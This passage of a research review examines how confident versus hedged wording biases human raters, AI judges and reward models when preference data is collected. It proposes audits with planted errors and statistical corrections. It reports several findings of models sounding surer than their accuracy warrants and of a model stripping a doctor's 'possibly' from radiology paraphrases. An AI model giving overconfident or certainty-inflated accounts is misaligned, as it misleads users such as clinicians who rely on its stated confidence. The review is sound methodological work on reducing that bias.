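Nine people who marked a sample of the same answers were about 87% accurate whatever the wording. They also had the correct answers, so the result shows that people can ignore tone when they have something to check against, which raters of open questions usually don't have.

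More recent models still react to hedges. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a less confident style, then asked six other models to review both versions. All six scored the more confident version higher more often than the less confident one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the more confident version but not the less confident one; the reverse was true for 2.8%. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time, but when its scores differed, it favoured the more confident version by 2.7 to 1.

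As in the experiments with people, hedges seem to matter more than boosters. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions clearly above them. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to confident versions, scores fell with all three models they tried, while removing boosters clearly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. Some of the penalty for hedging may be reasonable, since a paper that says its method "may" work claims less than one that says it does.

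The same study also compared rewrites with richer and plainer vocabulary, and none of the six models clearly favoured either kind. This is only weak evidence about complex wording, because the two sets differed by less than a year of schooling on a readability formula and both were at postgraduate level. A bigger difference might matter, especially as Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models penalise jargon less than people do.

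Replacing human raters with AI judges would therefore still reward models for sounding sure, and it might penalize hedging more. A model that admits doubt would lose points with a judge that had been given the correct answer.

### How sure current models sound

Models from 2025 and 2026 still often sound surer than they should, though their tone gives some indication of whether they are right. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged wrong answers more often than right ones, but gave most wrong answers without any warning. Ulmer and colleagues found large differences among five commercial models. In some tests a model's hedges and boosters matched its accuracy perfectly, while in others a model sounded surer when it was wrong.

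Models also make other people's statements sound more certain. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, it made 20% of them sound more certain, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing. A doctor's "possibly" can disappear this way. RLHF may cause this, but a model could also learn it from news stories, which often leave out the caution in scientific findings.

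Developers have published little detail about how they deal with the problem, even those that acknowledge it, such as Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried a simple remedy in 2023. They added a user request for truthful replies before the Claude 2 preference model scored an answer. The answers it then picked were less likely to endorse a misconception, but still more likely than those picked by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. No company appears to have said whether it now corrects its reward models for confident wording.

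## How to collect preference data that depends less on wording

Developers can take measures to reduce the effect of wording when they recruit raters, design the task and analyse the results. Researchers have tested almost none of these measures directly against confident or difficult wording. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes, and those experiments did not vary the tone. Developers should therefore check that any measure they adopt works on their own raters. An audit with planted errors can do this for well under a thousand dollars in raters' pay.

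### Choosing raters

Confident wording should influence raters least on subjects they know, but no one appears to have tested whether specialists are harder to mislead with tone. General raters do miss errors that take specialist understanding to spot. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the task's rules about what to count, although the rules appeared on every screen.

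Specialists are expensive. AI companies pay some lawyers $400 an hour. A cheaper option, also untested as a way to reduce the effect of wording, is to give applicants a paid trial in their own field. The trial should mix answers containing planted errors with correct ones, so that false alarms can be counted too. It can screen out the weakest applicants but can't rank the rest, because a rater who catches 60% of errors in the long run will usually catch between 8 and 16 of the 20 errors in a trial.

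Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Recruiting only sceptics could still reduce accuracy when few answers are wrong. In the study, four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, which favours people who flag readily. If a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly flags 5 points more of the correct answers, the sceptic's accuracy is 3.6 points higher than other people's when four in seven answers are wrong, but 3.5 points lower when one in ten is wrong. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters instead.

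Keeping the same raters may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of raters. Practice probably explains much of the gain, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

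### Time, pay and sources

A rater who is paid a fixed sum per pair earns less per hour by checking answers. Hourly pay removes this penalty, but no one seems to have tested whether it makes raters less sensitive to tone, and some raters may just work more slowly. Bonuses have not worked well so far. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants £0.75 on top of £1.95 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference, but it was worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant, so a larger bonus might still work.

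Raters' judgments also depend on how much work each option on the form requires. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong, while accepting a figure took no extra work. They flagged fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the other half. However, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and 79% of participants flagged it, so reluctance to flag would have raised accuracy on that figure.

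A form that asks for an explanation only when a rater reports an error could discourage reports in the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them, but they have not tested this.

There is better evidence for giving raters sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups and gave each person 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, and people who also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages judged 73% correctly.

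Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, which costs 59 cents at $14 an hour, the minimum that Si and colleagues paid. Checking an answer with ten such claims would cost almost $6 per rater, so a developer may be able to afford it only for a sample of answers. The passages also lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on those.

Raters may prefer an inaccurate answer even when they have access to sources. In experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, many participants still preferred a false reply when they had to verify a sentence from it.

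### Labelling accuracy separately

When a form asks only which answer is better, raters can favour tone over accuracy without anyone noticing. A separate question about accuracy can reveal this, but the order of the questions matters. The priming effect found by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters who check for errors first will give accuracy more weight in their overall choice, which a developer may want. Raters who choose first may judge the facts in their preferred answer too kindly. Assigning the two questions to different people avoids both effects but means paying two raters instead of one.

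Raters who label accuracy can check a plain list of an answer's claims instead of the answer itself, just as experts who supply reference labels can. A developer could have a model write the lists, but no one appears to have compared labelling from these lists with ordinary labelling. The method fails if the model changes a claim while extracting it, so someone should compare a sample of the lists with the original answers.

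The format of the question can also change which answer raters prefer. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students score answers one at a time and choose between the same answers in pairs. The students agreed with one another about equally in both formats (0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, where 0 is the level expected by chance). But when they converted each student's scores into choices, with ties allowed, these matched the same student's direct choices only 60% of the time. A developer who will train on choices should therefore test raters on choices too.

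With both preference and accuracy labels, the developer can find the pairs in which raters preferred a false answer to a correct one and discard them or reverse the preference. This method is only as reliable as the accuracy labels, and it too has not been tested directly.

### Instructions for hedged answers

Without guidance, raters are likely to mark hedged answers down. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that users strongly disliked tentative answers. An instruction to reward "appropriate uncertainty" would probably not change this much. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that definitions are abstract, so raters can apply the same one differently.

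Examples leave less room for interpretation. Instructions could separate whether a claim is true from whether its tone fits the evidence:

| Answer | What the sources show | What the rater should record |
|---|---|---|
| Russia probably has the most time zones. | France has more | Factual error, despite the hedge |
| France probably has the most time zones. | This is well established | Correct, but less sure than it should be |
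| France has the most time zones if you count its overseas territories. | This is well established | Correct, and as sure as it should be |
| The town may have had 5,000 people in 1400. | Historians' estimates vary widely | Correct, and as sure as it should be |

The "if" in the third answer states what the claim depends on and does not express doubt, so raters should not treat it as a hedge.

After judging the facts, the rater would say whether the answer sounds more sure than the sources justify, less sure, or about right. The instructions for the overall choice would then say never to count "about right" against an answer. Raters need sources to answer this question, so it adds to the work of checking.

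No published experiment appears to have tested instructions like these. If they fail, it will most likely be because raters learn to approve of every hedge and the model then learns to hedge everything. The developer can check for this by including answers that hedge well-known facts and seeing whether raters still mark those answers as less confident than they should be.

### AI help for raters

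AI help saves time, but it can lead raters into the AI's own mistakes. Si and colleagues gave one group ChatGPT's explanation of why each claim was true or false, which ChatGPT had based on the same ten Wikipedia passages. These people were right 74% of the time, about as often as those who read the passages themselves, and needed only 1.0 minute per claim. The results look very different once the claims that ChatGPT got wrong are separated from the rest:

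| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. Showing people arguments for both sides prevented most of this harm but also removed much of the explanations' benefit.

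ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so a person who accepted them all would have done slightly better than the group that read its explanations. Adding raters would not help when the explanation is misleading. If three people judge independently and each has a 35% chance of being right, their majority is right only 28% of the time. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but their result gives no reason to expect raters to catch the remaining ones.

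Jain and colleagues divided the sentences between people and an AI rater instead. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid attempts that gave this verdict became its confidence. People judged only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower:

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
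|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low, so combining the two was more accurate than either alone. The combination needed human judgments for only 15% of the sentences.

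The weakness of this method is that nobody checks the sentences the AI rater is confident about. The figures imply that it got about 125 of those 1,638 sentences wrong, roughly three quarters of the errors left in the best combination. If confident wording fools the AI rater as well, these mistakes could include many of the errors that such wording hides. Having people check a random sample of these sentences would show how common such mistakes are.

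Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help for people judging the uncertain sentences. Accuracy clearly rose only when people saw search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. With this help, people were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

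The benefit of showing evidence is less certain than it appears from these figures. With nine comparisons, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test by luck is up to about 37%. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is also between an early round and a later one, when the raters had more practice. In the last round, unaided raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and seeing evidence no longer gave a clear benefit. Seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made people less accurate overall.

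A developer who uses AI to help raters should start by showing them the AI's findings but not its conclusions, then test again once the raters have had practice.

### Preference collection as social-science measurement

Social scientists have studied for sixty years how to tell whether a survey answer reflects a real opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that choices like these are part of that problem. Developers have mostly worked on combining and modelling preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should first ask whether the raters had any. Some raters form a preference on the spot, some have no opinion but answer because the form requires it, and others misunderstand the task.

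Real preferences should stay the same when a rater sees the same item again. In PRISM, a public preference dataset, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items as an inexpensive check of consistency.

But exact repeats can't detect a steady bias, because a rater who always favours confident answers will give the same response every time and pass. To find this bias, the developer must repeat the content in different wording. In a similar test on a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated two requests with much the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. This figure is based on only three pairs of requests, and they were not perfect matches. One pair consisted of a request for a way to increase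 a reactor's reactivity rapidly and a request for a way to maximize its power output, which a rater could reasonably judge differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues take seriously the objection that models trained on these data work well, but they note that evaluations may share the flaws of the training data. They also leave open whether removing unstable raters improves a reward model. In the harm dataset, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore also remove a point of view from the data.

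### An audit with planted errors

An audit applies the same idea to accuracy by showing raters the same error in two wordings. Suppose a developer takes 400 answers that experts have confirmed as correct and plants one error in each of 200 of them. The developer writes a hedged version and a confident version of every answer, both making the same claims, which gives 800 items. Forty raters judge 20 items each, five from each combination of accuracy and wording, and no rater sees both versions of an answer. The developer mixes the items into ordinary work so that raters don't start looking for planted errors.

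Judging the 800 audit items at three minutes each takes 40 hours and costs $560 at $14 an hour. Preparing the answers will probably cost more. If one item in twenty is an audit item, raters must judge 16,000 items in total, so a smaller project would need to include audit items more often.

Suppose the 200 planted errors give these results:

| | Missed when confident | Caught when confident |
|---|---|---|
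| Missed when hedged | 56 | 24 |
| Caught when hedged | 48 | 72 |

Raters missed 80 errors in hedged wording (40%) and 104 in confident wording (52%). Only the errors with different outcomes in the two wordings reveal an effect. If b is the number missed only when confident, c the number missed only when hedged, and n the number of errors, then

difference = (b − c) / n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

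With b = 48, c = 24 and n = 200, the difference is 12 percentage points and the margin is 8.1, so the interval runs from about 4 to 20. The formula treats the errors as independent, but each rater judges several, so the developer should confirm the result with a mixed-effects model.

Ratings of the 200 correct answers can show why raters missed more errors. Suppose raters wrongly flagged 44 of them (22%) when the wording was hedged and 30 (15%) when it was confident. Sensitivity (d′) would then be almost the same, at 1.03 for hedged answers and 0.99 for confident ones, but the flagging threshold would rise from 0.26 to 0.54. The interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.42 to 0.34, so a moderate loss of sensitivity would remain possible.

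The developer should decide before the audit what result would change the procedure. One reasonable rule is to act if the interval excludes zero and the difference is at least 5 points, which this example satisfies. The 5 points are a judgment, as no one has established how large a gap does real damage to a reward model. The right change depends on the rest of the results:

| Result | Change to make |
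|---|---|
| Raters miss more confident errors and raise fewer false alarms on confident answers | Have other raters label accuracy from plain lists of claims |
| Raters miss more confident errors but raise as many false alarms | Provide sources and more time |
| Raters miss most errors in both wordings | Replace the raters or provide sources, whatever the effect of tone |
| The interval includes both zero and large differences | Plant more errors before deciding |

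After any change, the developer should repeat the audit with new errors. If raters miss fewer errors but mark many more correct statements as wrong, the change may only have made them more suspicious.

An audit of this size can reveal a large effect of wording but can't show that the effect is negligible. Even if wording made no difference, it would take at least 550 planted errors to reduce the margin to 5 points. Because hedges seem to matter more than boosters, a third version in plain statements is worth adding if the budget allows. The same design works for complexity, with simple and difficult versions that sound equally confident.

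### Correcting for wording after collection

Termignon and colleagues expect voters to favour confident answers even when the information is no better, and doubt that developers can eliminate such biases while collecting data. Public leaderboards try to remove the effects of style afterwards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. With a measure of wording added in the same way, the formula is

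P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × (w_A − w_B))

Here β is a model's strength, w measures an answer's wording, such as how assertive it sounds, and γ is how strongly that wording affects votes. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates β and γ together, and the corrected ranking uses only β.

Suppose model A meets model B 1,000 times. In half of the meetings A's answer sounds one unit more assertive, and in the other half the two sound equally assertive:

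| A's tone | Votes | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more assertive | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| Same as B's | 500 | 240 (48%) |

A wins 54% of all votes and ranks first. When the tone is equal, the formula reduces to β_A − β_B = ln(0.48 / 0.52), or −0.08. When A sounds more assertive, the total is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, so γ is 0.49. The corrected ranking puts B slightly ahead, but the margin of error on the 48% is more than four points, so the two models may be equal.

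The calculation works only because A sometimes sounds no surer than B. If A sounded one unit surer every time, developers could estimate only the sum of β_A − β_B and γ from the votes, not each one separately. They can avoid this by collecting comparisons in which each model's tone varies. Models may not vary their tone enough unless asked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that 21 models gave answers reflecting such similar values that preference data built from them could not capture many people's preferences. Asking one model to write four deliberately different answers worked better than sampling from all 21. The study was about values, but developers likewise can't learn when people would accept a hedge if none of the answers in the dataset are hedged.

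The size of the correction also depends on who votes and what they ask. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports estimates for answer length of 0.17 from one set of votes and 0.39 from another, while Arena published 0.25 in 2024. Caoui found that users valued complex language in mathematics and coding but disliked it in most requests for practical guidance, so a single estimate for complexity may average out opposite reactions. A developer should therefore estimate γ separately for each kind of task.

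Correction can change a ranking a great deal without making it a better measure of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to about 127,000 votes from the French comparison site. When they adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. The original ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of model capabilities, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. On narrower tests, the comparison was too uncertain to favour either ranking. They recommend publishing both. They did not measure hedges or boosters, and no public leaderboard appears to correct for them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* does describe adding emoji and emotional tone to the correction.

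Reward models need a different solution. On a leaderboard, β is a single number for each model, so it can't vary with the tone of an answer. A reward model takes the whole answer as input and can learn to reward assertive wording directly, which leaves no separate effect for γ to remove. Developers can instead add counter-examples to the training data or alter the reward model after training. Bharadwaj, Leng, Fein and their colleagues reported mixed results with these methods.

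### When confidence deserves credit

The main objection to correction is that confidence can be informative, and removing its effect then punishes models that are right to sound sure. The problem arises even if raters ignore tone completely. Suppose, as in the example for Bayes' rule, that two thirds of the sure answers are right, compared with a quarter of the unsure ones. Suppose also that raters respond only to accuracy and choose a right answer over a wrong one 73% of the time. When a sure answer meets an unsure one, there are four possibilities:

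| Sure answer | Unsure answer | How often | Sure answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 50.0% | 73% |
| Right | Right | 16.7% | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25.0% | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.3% | 27% |

Overall, the confident answer wins about 60% of the time. The correction would count this as an effect of tone, set γ at about 0.39, and lower the scores of confident answers that won because they were right.

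Separate accuracy labels offer a way out. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × (w_A − w_B) + α × (a_A − a_B))

where α is how much raters value accuracy. In the example, α would be 1 and γ would fall to zero, since tone has no effect once accuracy is known. In real votes, whatever remains in γ would be closer to the effect of tone itself. The developer would then remove only that part and keep the credit for accuracy.

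This correction is only as good as the accuracy labels. If the labels contain random mistakes, γ again includes some of the effect of accuracy, and the correction penalizes justified confidence too much. If the labellers are themselves more lenient with confident answers, part of the effect of tone is counted as accuracy, and the correction is too small. Having labellers check plain lists of claims should reduce this second problem. Labellers also won't have time to check every claim.

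Accuracy labels also can't show what users want. Someone who asks for a cover letter may reasonably prefer the more assertive draft, and correcting for tone would remove that real preference. Some users will still want direct answers to factual questions, and these serve them well when the evidence is strong. Correcting for tone is therefore easiest to defend on factual questions, when raters with sources have marked an answer as more confident than the evidence justifies.
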